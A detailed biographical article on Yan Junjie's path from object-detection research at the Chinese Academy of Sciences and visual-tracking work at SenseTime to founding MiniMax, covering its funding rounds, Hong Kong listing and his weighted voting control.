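# Yan Junjie: his career from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and SenseTime to MiniMax

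## Education and doctoral research, 2006 to 2015

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰, born 1989) is a Chinese computer-vision researcher who founded MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer, and runs it as chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. MiniMax builds foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its models produce text, video, speech and music, and are used in consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the chat app Talkie, and in a platform for businesses and programmers. Some, including the M2 language model of late 2025, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual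 work. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* describes AGI more loosely as AI that supports "an increasingly broad range of human intellectual and creative tasks". MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026.

### Degrees and supervisor

According to his biography in the annual report, Yan received a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Southeast University in June 2010 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in July 2015. He also did postdoctoral research at Tsinghua University. MiniMax's *Management Team* investor page lists the same dates for his degrees. Neither biography dates the Tsinghua post, which the Wikipedia article *Yan Junjie* places in the computer science department.

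The same Wikipedia article gives 2006 as the year he graduated from Southeast University, when he would have been 16 or 17. That is almost certainly the year he enrolled. Tech Buzz China's researcher profile *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026) lists his years there as 2006 to 2010, which agrees with the company's date.

The company biographies omit the title of Yan's thesis and the name of his supervisor. Wikipedia lists Stan Z. Li, a CASIA researcher, as his academic advisor. Li is the last-named author on Yan's main doctoral papers and the corresponding author on the best known of them, as supervisors usually are. This is good circumstantial evidence that Li supervised him, though a university record would be stronger. The papers are also the best available guide to what the doctorate contained.

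Several researchers publish under the name Junjie Yan. The *Junjie Yan* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, only disambiguates the name and does not represent one person's work. The MiniMax founder's papers from 2014 and 2015 carry a CASIA address and have Li and his colleague Zhen Lei as coauthors.

### Object detection before deep learning

Most of those papers concern object detection, which means locating objects of a given kind in an image and marking each with a box. Around 2010, the usual approach treated detection as classification. A program slid a window across the image at many positions and sizes, described each window's contents with features engineers had designed by hand, and used a classifier to determine whether the window contained an object such as a car. An image of 640 by 480 pixels yields about a million windows, as Yan, Yu and colleagues noted in *Object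 Detection by Labeling Superpixels*, so classifying each window has to take little computation.

The classic fast detector, by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, compared the brightness of neighboring rectangles and discarded most image windows after a few tests. It found faces in real time but worked poorly when their appearance varied widely. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) gave a richer description by recording how strongly, and in which directions, the brightness changes within each small cell of the image.

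The deformable part model, the work of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, builds on HOG. It won the Pascal VOC detection challenge, then the field's main competition, three years running from 2007, and *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) ranks it as the peak of the traditional methods. The idea is that an object is a whole with parts that can move a little. A "root" filter, a grid of weights, covers the whole object, and smaller filters cover the parts. Training works out where the parts should be without anyone labeling them. For a candidate position, the model computes

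score = w₀·φ(p₀) + Σₜ [ wₜ·φ(pₜ) − dₜ·δ(pₜ, p₀) ]

Here p₀ is the position of the root and pₜ that of part t, φ stands for the HOG features at a position, and each w holds the weights of one filter. The first term measures how well the whole object matches. Inside the brackets, each part's match adds to the score, and a penalty is subtracted if the part is away from its expected place. δ is a quadratic function of the displacement, and d determines the size of the penalty. For each root position, the program tries the possible places for each part and keeps the one with the highest score after the penalty. Since every part is connected directly to the root, the program can place the parts independently. A bicycle seen from the front looks little like one seen from the side, so a full detector holds several such models per category. Yan's tests used six, each with eight parts.

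### The fastest deformable part model

This matching is slow. On one thread of a 2.66 GHz Intel processor, the standard software took 12.23 seconds to search one Pascal VOC image for one category. Other groups had already cut that about tenfold. The cascade version, by Felzenszwalb, Ross Girshick and David McAllester, scores the root first, adds the parts one at a time, and drops a position as soon as its running score falls below a threshold. It took 1.45 seconds: 0.46 to compute the HOG features, 0.15 for the root and 0.84 for the parts.

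Yan, Lei and colleagues (2014) started from that point in *The Fastest Deformable Part Model for Object Detection*, a paper for CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences. They observed that each of the three steps was too slow for practical use even if the other two took no time, so they worked on speeding up all three.

The root filter has to visit every position, which leaves the filter itself as the place to save. Applying a filter of m by n cells takes mn multiplications per position for each feature plane. If the filter has rank r, it is a sum of r products of a column and a row. The program can then apply the columns and rows in turn, at a cost of r(m + n). A 10-by-10 filter of rank 2 needs 40 multiplications instead of 100. Ordinary training does not produce low-rank filters, so Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective, the nuclear norm, which is the sum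 of the filter's singular values:

minimize μ‖W‖∗ + ½‖W‖² + C × (classification loss)

W is the root filter, and μ sets how much accuracy to trade for speed. Each training step corrects the filter using examples it gets wrong, then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value, setting any that would become negative to zero. The resulting filters had rank 2 or 3, and the time for the root step fell from 0.15 to 0.08 seconds. The detector can later rescore the surviving positions with the original filter, so an approximate first pass need not hurt the final result.

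When evaluating parts, the existing cascade spent about half its running time on near-duplicate detections, an average of 21.85 for each one the program finally kept. Positions unlikely to contain an object also tended to be next to others like them. The new cascade compares each position with the 5-by-5 block around it. If a neighbor scores much higher, it drops the position, since the final clean-up would delete it anyway. If a position scores very low, it drops the whole block without evaluating the rest. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds as aggressively as they could without losing any labeled object in the training set. This change saved the most time, reducing 0.84 seconds to 0.14.

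The third change is the simplest and does not alter the output. HOG needs the direction and strength of the brightness change at every pixel, which are normally slow to calculate. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a horizontal or vertical difference can take only 511 values. Yan and colleagues computed the direction and strength for all 511 × 511 combinations in advance and stored them in tables. Looking them up cut this step from 0.46 to 0.07 seconds.

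They measured the result on Pascal VOC 2007, which has 20 object categories. Average precision is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms, and the last column gives its mean over the categories. Times are for one category in one image.

| Method | HOG features (s) | Root and parts (s) | Total (s) | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.46 | 11.77 | 12.23 | 30.7 |
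| Branch and bound | 0.46 | 2.75 | 3.21 | 26.7 |
| Coarse to fine | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.66 | 28.9 |
| Fourier transform | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 30.5 |
| Cascade | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.45 | 30.6 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 30.4 |

The new detector's precision was 0.2 points lower than the cascade's. Yan and colleagues claimed a fourfold speed-up, though by their own timings it was fivefold. The detector took 0.29 seconds per image to search for a single category, or three to four images a second. Searching for all 20 categories would take about four and a half seconds on the same thread, even with the HOG features computed only once. The "fastest" claim holds only among deformable part models. A Viola–Jones-style detector that they trained for comparison took 0.12 seconds, but its precision was just 15.4%.

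The method looks better on tasks with one kind of object. On the Caltech pedestrian benchmark it missed 42% of pedestrians, against 41% for the most accurate rival, Yan's own detector from the year before. The new method processed 10 frames a second, or about 40 with six processor cores, compared with 1.2 for the older detector. On a set of 205 photographs with 468 faces, it reached an average precision of 93.7%, five points above a leading academic method, and ran about 100 times as fast. Part of the lead in precision may come from the training data, because Yan and colleagues used faces from everyday photographs, while the academic method was trained on Multi-PIE, a collection with less varied faces. They intended their method for video surveillance and human–computer interaction.

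### What replaced it

The hand-designed features were the part model's weak point, and the work to speed them up came late. At the same 2014 conference, Girshick and colleagues presented R-CNN, which classifies candidate regions with a convolutional neural network, a model that learns its own features from data. A few months later, *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* showed that each step of the part model's computation has an equivalent network layer, and that replacing HOG with learned features made the part model significantly more accurate.

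Neural detectors then completely replaced the older model. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and classifies them within one network, YOLO and SSD predict boxes in a single pass, and DETR, built on the transformer architecture, needs no step to delete duplicate boxes. According to *Object Detection in 20 Years*, some of the older model's techniques survive in its successors, including retraining on background patches that the detector mistakes for objects. Yan's speed-ups depended on HOG and part filters, so they lost most of their purpose when detectors stopped using these.

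### Papers with Bin Yang

Yan was also working with a younger student at CASIA, Bin Yang. Their first joint paper, *Aggregate Channel Features for Multi-view Face Detection* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2014), describes another way to make detection fast, which was to keep the Viola–Jones design but give it better features. They turned each image into ten "channels": three for color, one for the strength of the brightness change and six for its direction. They then shrank the channels by a factor of four and used the pixel values directly as features. This gives 4,000 features for an 80-by-80 window, compared with 160,000 for a 24-by-24 window in the original Viola–Jones design. With separate detectors for different head angles, the system ran at 42 frames a second on 640-by-480 images, and its accuracy was competitive with what were then the best methods. The credit belongs primarily to Yang,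 whose homepage describes the paper as a bachelor's thesis and the winner of a best student paper award.

A year later, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2015) compromised with deep learning in *Convolutional Channel Features*. They observed on their poster that adding more hand-made filters, from tens up to thousands, had stopped improving results. Neural networks did better but needed more computation and storage. The researchers took only the early layers of an already trained network and fed the output to a forest of decision trees, without retraining the network for each task. They reported state-of-the-art results in pedestrian detection, face detection, edge detection and candidate region generation.

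This is the same Bin Yang who later cofounded MiniMax. His homepage lists both papers and includes MiniMax among his past workplaces, and Tech Buzz China's *YANG Bin (杨斌)* (2026) also links him to CASIA, Toronto and MiniMax. That profile calls the two men classmates and dates Yang's master's degree from CASIA to 2014. Both details are hard to reconcile with Yang's bachelor's thesis, which was published that same year. Yan was then about a year from his doctorate, so "labmates" would be closer than "classmates".

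### Neural networks and industry

Yan's own move to neural networks is clearest in the superpixel paper, published in 2015. By then the leading detectors proposed about 2,000 candidate regions per image and classified each one, so they missed any object without a good candidate. On ImageNet, a larger benchmark, the candidates covered 91.7% of objects by a loose standard of overlap but only 25.5% by a strict one. Yan and colleagues instead divided the image into a few hundred superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, and assigned each patch to an object or to the background. They chose the assignment that best matched a neural network's classifications while keeping similar neighboring patches together and using few objects. The method used fewer and shallower networks than GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, but scored higher, with a mean average precision of 45.0% against 43.9%. It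 still relied partly on candidate regions, because it took its classifications and its starting point from R-CNN.

That paper lists Yan at both CASIA and Alibaba's Institute of Data Science and Technology. Lin (2026), in the press profile *MiniMax*, writes that Yan arrived at Baidu's research institute in 2014, which is possible, but the paper gives a Baidu affiliation only for his coauthor Yinan Yu. Yan's plans at the time were apparently modest. According to the Wikipedia article, which relies here on Bloomberg News, he told friends as a doctoral student that he wanted to be a Java developer at IBM, earning about 280,000 yuan ($40,000) a year.

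## Research and management at SenseTime, 2015 to 2021

Yan has since confirmed the Baidu internship. *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports a November 2026 podcast interview in which he recalled working under Yu Kai at Baidu's deep learning institute in 2014. He had already published dozens of computer-vision papers, but the success of AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying images, had shaken him. He wanted a company with enough graphics processors (GPUs) to find out how far deep learning could go. By his account, he could use a third of Baidu's GPUs at the peak, and he and another intern came third in that year's ImageNet challenge.

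According to the newsletter Turing Post, he worked on speech recognition at Baidu instead. It quotes him saying "we were doing speech recognition" there, but "we" could easily mean Baidu as a whole. His papers from those years fit image work better. He moved to SenseTime in 2015.

### The company and his posts

Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded SenseTime with his team in 2014. According to a newspaper article that SenseTime reproduces on its website, the firm began with computer vision and later added language processing, decision-making and content generation. Its best-known technology was facial recognition. Its Smart City business sold software that analyzes the feeds from a city's cameras. By the end of Yan's time at SenseTime, its catalog included lung diagnosis for doctors, temperature checks for office workers, a platform for subway systems and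 computing power for drug screening, according to the company's pandemic brochure, *AI 抗疫“以人为本”* (2021). Investors paid for much of this growth. The company raised over $1 billion between 2017 and 2018, according to TMTPost's *SenseTime Co-founder Xu Bing Steps Down*.

The firmest source on Yan's own career at SenseTime is his biography in MiniMax's annual report. It states that he spent "more than six years" there, in positions such as vice president and vice-head of its research institute, but doesn't date either post. According to the Wikipedia article *Yan Junjie*, he started as an intern in 2015. That fits, because he left at the end of 2021 after more than six years, so he must have arrived by the end of 2015, within months of his doctorate. His postdoctoral research at Tsinghua was therefore either very short or overlapped with the job. Lin writes that he rose from intern to vice president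 in seven years, but he was hardly at SenseTime that long. Lin is probably counting the calendar years from 2015 to 2021, and the promotion must have come earlier.

KrASIA's *After DJI, SenseTime alumni emerge as a new draw for investors*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that Yan was also chief technology officer of the Smart City business, as does Lin. MiniMax's biography doesn't mention this post, but it introduces his roles with "positions such as", so its list may not be complete. KrASIA also reports that Yan led a team of 700 and helped advance the company's facial recognition algorithms, but doesn't specify which post he led the team in. If the figure is right, his team at SenseTime was far larger than MiniMax's full-time staff of 415 at the end of 2025.

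TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* describes Yan's duties as building deep learning toolchains and underlying algorithms, and developing general intelligence technologies. A toolchain is the software that researchers use to train models and get them running in products. His work seems to have served many product teams, which would help explain the size of the group. An early MiniMax employee told 36Kr that the company borrowed heavily from SenseTime and Baidu when it set up its technical teams and evaluation methods, including how it organized data labeling.

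Lin also says that Yan's short-handed team used an algorithm called "All for One" to beat the rival firms Megvii and Yitu in a 2018 contest. Lin does not name the customer or the test, so the story is hard to check, and the published research is a better guide to the technical work.

### Visual tracking with Siamese networks

One line of that research concerns tracking, in which a program is given a box around an object in the first frame of a video and has to find the same object in every later frame. Unlike the detectors in Yan's doctoral papers, which learned each category from many examples, a tracker gets only one example, and the object can be anything.

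Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *SiamRPN++*, a paper that Yan coauthored, started from a popular design called a Siamese network. It passes two images through the same neural network and compares the results:

f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b

Here z is the template, a small patch around the target in the first frame, and x is a larger patch of the new frame, where the program searches for the target. φ is the network that turns each patch into a grid of features, and b is a constant. The symbol ∗ stands for cross-correlation, in which the program slides the template's features across those of the larger patch and, at each position, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The part model's filters worked in much the same way, except that here the filter comes from a picture of the target instead of from training on a category. The result is a map of similarity scores that peaks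 where the new frame looks most like the template. The method is fast because the program computes the template's features only once.

A peak gives the target's position but not its bounding box, so SiamRPN, an earlier 2018 paper by Li, Yan and three others, added a region proposal network like the one in Faster R-CNN. In the version used for *SiamRPN++*, the network scores each of five preset boxes at every position as target or background and corrects the box's location and size.

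These trackers used shallow feature networks, usually with no more than five convolutional layers, even though deeper networks such as the 50-layer ResNet-50 had improved most other vision tasks. Researchers had tried deeper networks in Siamese trackers without any gain.

Li and colleagues traced the failure to padding. A convolution combines each point with its neighbors, and points at the edge lack some of them. Without padding, the grid shrinks at every layer, so deep networks add a border of zeros. Matching by cross-correlation assumes that if the target moves within the search region, the map of scores shifts by the same amount and otherwise stays the same. The zeros break this assumption because they make features near the border differ from those in the middle, and the network can use the difference to infer position. The usual training examples had the target in the center of the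 search region, so a padded network could do well in training by always predicting the center.

To test this, they trained a padded network three times, moving the target away from the center by a random distance of up to 0, 16 or 32 pixels. They then combined its score maps over a set of test images. With no shift, the scores near the border dropped to zero whatever the images contained. With larger shifts, the maps came closer to the real distribution of targets. The remedy was to train with random shifts, so that the target's position was no longer predictable. On VOT2018, a standard tracking benchmark, a ResNet-50 tracker trained without shifts scored only 0.14, and they found that a shift of up to 64 pixels was vital. The padding still breaks the rule, but the shifts stop the network from learning to exploit this.

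With that obstacle gone, they made three more changes:

- They took features from three depths of ResNet-50, ran a separate region proposal network on each, and added the outputs using learned weights. Early layers hold colors and shapes, which help to place the box, while later ones hold more about what the object is.
- They replaced the matching step. In SiamRPN it had required a module with 20 million parameters, against 4 million for the feature network itself, and the imbalance made training difficult. The new version matches each feature channel separately and needs a tenth of the parameters.
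- They retrained the whole network for tracking instead of leaving the ResNet as it was after learning to classify images.

The table shows what these changes contributed. The VOT2018 figure is the expected average overlap, which rises when the predicted boxes fit the target well and falls when the tracker loses it. The OTB2015 figure summarizes how often the predicted box overlaps the true one enough to meet standards ranging from loose to strict.

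| Feature network | Depths used | Matching | Retrained | VOT2018 | OTB2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | one | old | no | 0.332 | 0.658 |
| AlexNet | one | new | no | 0.355 | 0.666 |
| ResNet-50 | middle only | new | yes | 0.374 | 0.678 |
| ResNet-50 | three | old | yes | 0.390 | 0.684 |
| ResNet-50 | three | new | no | 0.395 | 0.673 |
| ResNet-50 | three | new | yes | 0.414 | 0.696 |

Most of the ResNet tracker's gain came from combining its three outputs. Depth alone helped less than the phrase "very deep networks" in the paper's title might suggest. The tracker scored 0.331 on VOT2018 with only the shallowest output and 0.320 with only the deepest, both worse than AlexNet with the same matching.

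The final score was the best on VOT2018, but with a clear weakness:

| Tracker | Expected average overlap | Accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.414 | 0.600 | 0.234 |
| LADCF | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.159 |
| MFT | 0.385 | 0.505 | 0.140 |
| SiamRPN | 0.383 | 0.586 | 0.276 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.326 | 0.569 | 0.337 |

SiamRPN++ drew the most accurate boxes but lost its target more often than LADCF and MFT, the two strongest entries in that year's VOT challenge. Li and colleagues attributed the losses to its fixed template. A Siamese tracker compares each frame with the first, while LADCF and MFT update their model of the target as its appearance changes.

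The lead was larger on newer benchmarks. On TrackingNet's 511 test videos, SiamRPN++ scored 73.3%, against 63.8% for the next best, DaSiamRPN. On LaSOT it scored 49.6%, about a quarter higher than the best tracker in that benchmark's original paper. It ran at 35 frames a second on one GPU and took 12 hours to train on eight. Later papers such as *SiamFC++* (2019) and *Tracking the Untrackable* (2020) cite both SiamRPN and SiamRPN++.

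Yan is the last of six authors on SiamRPN++, and a note credits the first three, Bo Li, Wei Wu and Qiang Wang, with equal contributions. By convention, the last author in computer vision is usually the senior researcher who leads the group or secures its resources. That matches Yan's position at SenseTime, but the paper does not specify individual contributions, so there is not enough evidence to credit him with the padding diagnosis. He is second of five authors on SiamRPN, which suggests a more direct part in the earlier design, and fifth of six on DaSiamRPN. Together, the three papers are good evidence that he was involved in the research program for at least a year.

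### Publication record and awards

His other SenseTime papers cover a wide range of topics. He is the last author of *FOTS* (2018), which finds and reads text in photographs with a single network, and of *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (2021), on training a model jointly on images and their captions. The second paper came out shortly before he left and is much closer to the foundation models he went on to build.

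MiniMax credits Yan with about 200 papers at leading conferences and journals and over 30,000 citations. Those totals cover his whole career, including his doctoral papers. The company does not name the database it used, and several other researchers share his name, so the totals may include their work. Even if the paper count is exact, it largely reflects the size and output of the groups he worked in and led, since nobody does the main work on 200 papers in little more than a decade.

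The same biography lists three awards from this period. In October 2019 Yan received two Wu Wenjun prizes (Chinese national awards for AI), one for natural science and one for technological progress. In February 2020 he received the first prize of the Guangdong Province Technology Invention Award. MiniMax does not say which projects earned them. Chinese science prizes commonly go to teams, so these awards are better evidence of his standing in the field than of any particular invention.

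### US restrictions on SenseTime

On October 7, 2019, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organizations, including SenseTime, to its Entity List. Suppliers need a license to export American goods, software or technology to a listed organization. The department said the 28 were implicated in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, where China was carrying out mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. SenseTime said that it was deeply disappointed, that it obeyed the law wherever it operated, and that it was developing a code of ethics for the use of its technology.

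The second measure came on December 10, 2021, when the Treasury Department put SenseTime on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which bars Americans from investing in their publicly traded securities. According to the Treasury, a SenseTime subsidiary had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said it had been caught up in a geopolitical dispute. It postponed a share sale it was about to hold in Hong Kong, relaunched it ten days later and listed on December 30, raising HK$5.8 billion.

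Neither measure names Yan. He was a senior manager, and press reports link him to both the Smart City business and facial recognition, but that is not evidence that he worked on the programs the Treasury described.

### Departure

According to Lin, Yan left SenseTime at the end of 2021, before its listing. MiniMax says his colleague Yun Yeyi's job at SenseTime ended in January 2022 but gives no month for Yan's departure. Since MiniMax dates from December 2021, Yan may have left only a few weeks before the listing.

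Lin presents this as a sacrifice, with Yan leaving before he could realize his wealth. That may be true, but a shareholder who resigns before a listing does not necessarily lose his shares, and Lin does not report what Yan held or what happened to it.

Yan most recently explained why he left on *Invest in Progress*, the podcast of the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage. His grandfather wanted to write a memoir but could not type and had trouble putting his memories in order. Yan thought AI ought to be able to help, but it could not. As 字母榜 reports the interview, he recalled that computer vision and speech recognition then mainly served businesses and were remote from what ordinary people needed. Lin dates the conversation with his grandfather to the Spring Festival of 2021, some ten months before Yan left. Yan also said that when he founded MiniMax he was sure AGI was worth pursuing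 but did not know when it would arrive.

Yan told the story to a friendly audience. TMTPost's *下跌周期中的MinMax* reports that the trust put about £20 million into MiniMax's share offering. He had also had five years by then to polish his account. Still, he has told it more than once, and it fits the consumer products MiniMax later made.

A second motive appears in an earlier interview with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, quoted by Turing Post. Yan said that a Chinese company, meaning Baidu, had discovered scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power, in around 2014, and then "we didn't capitalize on it". Turing Post describes this as a regret that haunted him, but the quoted remark only describes a missed opportunity.

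Turing Post adds several other influences without quoting Yan on them. It says that Yan, a keen player of the video game Dota 2, was captivated in 2019 when an OpenAI system beat the world's best teams, and that the GPT-3 paper later convinced him of what foundation models could do. Both are plausible for someone with his interests. The newsletter's account of SenseTime is less convincing. It claims that vision work there was turning into maintenance and that general intelligence "was not part of the plan", but TMTPost lists general intelligence technologies among Yan's responsibilities at the company. He may have found the company's commitment too small, but that is an inference, and his published reasons include no complaint about SenseTime.

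## Founding MiniMax: partners, investors and voting control

Yan set up MiniMax's parent company in the Cayman Islands on June 30, 2021, about six months before he left SenseTime. He owned 98.5%, and someone the company describes only as a former employee owned the other 1.5%. Subsidiaries followed in Shanghai on November 3 and in Beijing on November 18. The first outside investors had signed by December 2 and paid by December 27. Research began in January 2022 with just over ten technical staff and cost a little more than US$80,000 that month.

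This sequence explains why sources disagree about the founding year. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, gives 2021. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) gives 2022, as does MiniMax itself. Another possible date is December 2021, when the first money arrived. For Yan's career the legal date is the most useful, because by the end of 2021 he already had a company, two Chinese subsidiaries and US$31 million. He was therefore both a SenseTime manager and the owner of his own company for some months. Founders often register a company before they resign, and MiniMax started its research only around the time he left.

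The name is a term from game theory, where a minimax player chooses the move whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

### The cofounders

MiniMax's annual report introduces Yan as "our founder", but a later note calls him and Yun Yeyi "our founders". Press accounts often add Yang Bin and Zhou Yucong.

Yun has the strongest claim of the three. She graduated from Johns Hopkins University in 2017 in electrical engineering, with additional majors in economics and mathematics, and joined SenseTime that September. There she managed fundraising and strategic investment, then became executive assistant to the chief executive and head of strategy. She was director of innovative business from January 2021 until she left a year later, in the month MiniMax began work. She was MiniMax's chief operating officer from December 2022 to March 2026 and is now its president. The company's draft listing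 document says that she "co-founded the Group" and has overseen hiring from the start. It credits Yan mainly with the models, Yun mainly with products, sales and daily operations, and both with attracting investors. Only she and Yan hold shares with extra votes.

Zhou looks more like an early employee. He studied mathematics and computer science at Beihang University, worked on algorithms at SenseTime from April 2018 to July 2019, and then moved to Huawei. He joined MiniMax in March 2022 as a researcher on visual models, now leads the company's work on them, and became an executive director in June 2025. At the start of 2025 he held options on 251,674 shares, or about 0.1% of the company. Later grants raised that to about a million, far below Yun's seven million shares and 3.8 million options.

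The role of Yang, Yan's former labmate, is the hardest to determine. He has evidently left MiniMax, since he lists it as a past workplace and the annual report does not include him among its directors or senior managers. He could be the former employee who held 1.5% at the start, but so could any other early colleague who has since left. If it was Yang, he was there from the first day and the press is right to call him a cofounder.

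### Seven private rounds

MiniMax raised money from private investors seven times before its listing. The dates below are when the last agreement in each round was made, and payment sometimes took much longer. The post-money valuation is the value of the whole company, including the new money, implied by the share price in that round.

| Round | Last agreement | Raised (US$ million) | Post-money valuation (US$ million) | Price per share (US$) |
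|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2, 2021 | 31.0 | 200.0 | 1.69 |
| Pre-A | March 29, 2022 | 50.0 | 550.0 | 4.22 |
| A | May 4, 2023 | 257.0 | 1,157.0 | 6.91 |
| A+ | July 6, 2023 | 50.0 | 1,600.0 | 8.81 |
| Pre-B | March 15, 2024 | 654.0 | 2,554.0 | 10.46 |
| Pre-B+ | December 4, 2024 | 123.5 | 3,123.5 | 12.28 |
| Pre-B++ | August 16, 2025 | 390.4 | 4,240.4 | 15.14 |

The total is US$1,555.9 million. MiniMax had no model when investors valued it at US$200 million in the first round, and its first, the text model abab 1, was still about a month away when they valued it at US$550 million in the second. Both rounds also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made it much easier for such companies to raise money. MiniMax attributes these early investments to Yan's reputation and experience and to Yun's skill in raising money. A company has reason to flatter its founders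 in such a document, but investors had little else to judge at that stage.

miHoYo, the developer of the video game *Genshin Impact*, was one of the first investors. MiniMax's paperwork dates its first investment to 2011, before either company existed. This must be a misprint for 2021, which would put miHoYo in the angel round. Its president, Liu Wei, joined MiniMax's board in April 2023. The venture firm IDG had paid for its main holding by the end of May 2023. Press accounts also count the investment firms Hillhouse and Yunqi among the early backers, and a fund controlled by Hillhouse held 1.2% shortly before the listing. Tencent had invested by June 2024 and held about 3% at that point.

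Alibaba probably first invested in MiniMax in the pre-B round of March 2024, the largest of the seven rounds, since one of its investment managers joined the board that month. By June 2024 it owned 15.7% of the company, more than any other outside shareholder.

Alibaba is also a major supplier of cloud services to MiniMax, so some of the money it invested comes back to it as revenue. MiniMax has used these services since 2022, before Alibaba had a seat on the board. According to MiniMax's annual report, the agreement in force at the listing allowed it to spend up to US$115 million on them in 2026, rising to US$135 million in 2028. The 2026 limit exceeds MiniMax's 2025 revenue of US$79 million. Alibaba in turn buys access to MiniMax's models, with a limit of US$0.65 million for 2026.

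MiniMax had spent only about 30% of its private funding by the time it prepared to list, and it ended 2025 with US$1.05 billion in cash and financial investments. Its private investors held preferred shares with special rights, including rights to appoint directors and to have the company buy back their shares. When MiniMax listed, the preferred shares became ordinary shares and those rights ended.

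### The Hong Kong listing

MiniMax's offer notice of December 31, 2025 set a price range of HK$151 to HK$165 a share. The final price was HK$165 (about US$21), about twelve times what the angel investors had paid. The company sold 29.2 million new shares for HK$4.8 billion. Its bankers then used an option to take another 4.4 million at the same price, which brought the total to HK$5.5 billion, or HK$5.29 billion after costs. MiniMax intends to spend 90% of this on research and development by the end of 2030.

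MiniMax's shares began trading on January 9, 2026. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) gives a first-day close of HK$345, a rise of 109%. Wang (2026), in *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut*, reports the same price and a market value of HK$106.7 billion. Zhang (2026), in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*, and Fakti both put the close at HK$335. The higher figure is probably right, because Zhang's report gives a peak gain of 108%, below the 109% gain at the HK$345 close, and so was probably written before the last trades.

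Yan sold none of his shares in the offering. At the first-day close they were worth about HK$27 billion, or US$3.5 billion, but the exchange's rules bar him from selling until January 8, 2027. By July 2026 the share price had fallen 80% from its peak, according to Shen's *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak* (2026).

### How Yan controls the votes

Funding rounds had reduced Yan's share of the company from 98.5% to about 46% by July 2023, when Yun had about 5%. With one vote per share, Yan would no longer have had a majority on his own. That month MiniMax adopted weighted voting rights. Yan and Yun received Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while everyone else has Class A shares, which carry one.

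His stake fell further when he gave up shares for employees. He held 100 million shares in early 2025 and 79.1 million by the listing. The difference equals the 20,890,736 shares that MiniMax set aside for its staff option plan, which covers 392 people.

According to the April 2026 annual report, Yan controls 74,102,534 of MiniMax's 81,102,534 Class B shares and 5,000,000 of its 232,532,774 Class A shares.

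Yan's votes = 10 × 74,102,534 + 5,000,000 = 746,025,340

All votes = 10 × 81,102,534 + 232,532,774 = 1,043,558,114

Dividing the first by the second gives 71.49%, the same figure that MiniMax reports. The table compares him with the other main shareholders.

| Holder | Shares | Share of company (%) | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 79,102,534 | 25.22 | 71.49 |
| Yun, without options | 7,000,000 | 2.23 | 6.71 |
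| Alibaba | 39,662,627 | 12.65 | 3.80 |
| miHoYo | 17,928,178 | 5.72 | 1.72 |
| All others | 169,941,969 | 54.18 | 16.28 |

Fakti's statement that Alibaba, miHoYo and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority own MiniMax is therefore misleading. Alibaba owns half as many shares as Yan but has about one-nineteenth as many votes.

Yan's economic interest is slightly smaller than the table suggests. He holds his Class A shares through MiniMax Matrix, a company in which Yun has a 32.9% stake. Without her part, he owns 24.7% of MiniMax, though he still controls all five million votes.

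These figures are out of date because MiniMax sold 35.6 million new Class A shares in July 2026. MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026), the notice completing that sale, puts Yan's stake at 22.65%. He now has 69.1% of the votes, down from over 70%. If holders of the convertible bonds issued at the same time convert them all at the initial price, his stake will fall to 21.46% and his share of the votes to 67.9%.

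MiniMax would have to issue about 413 million more Class A shares, more than all the shares it has now, before Yan lost his voting majority. At that point he would own only about 10% of the company. He would lose votes faster by giving shares away, because a Class B share loses its extra votes when it passes to someone else. In July 2026 he promised shares equal to 5% of the company to staff and open-source work, according to Securities Times' *MiniMax CEO闫俊杰发布全员信*. If they all came from his Class B holding, he would be left with about 62% of the votes.

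### Limits on his control

Hong Kong's listing rules suspend the extra votes for five kinds of decision, known as reserved matters. On these, each share has one vote whatever its class:

- changing the company's constitution
- changing the rights of a class of shares
- appointing or removing an independent director
- appointing or removing the auditor
- voluntarily winding up the company

On such matters Yan has 22.65% of the votes instead of 69.1%. He is still the largest shareholder, but the others can outvote him.

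Yan cannot sell his extra votes or leave them to an heir. They end if he dies, if he leaves the board, or if the exchange finds him incapacitated or unfit to be a director. Only the election of independent directors is a reserved matter, and Yan is an executive director, so he could use all ten votes per share in a vote on his own seat. This limits other shareholders' power to end his extra votes by removing him from the board.

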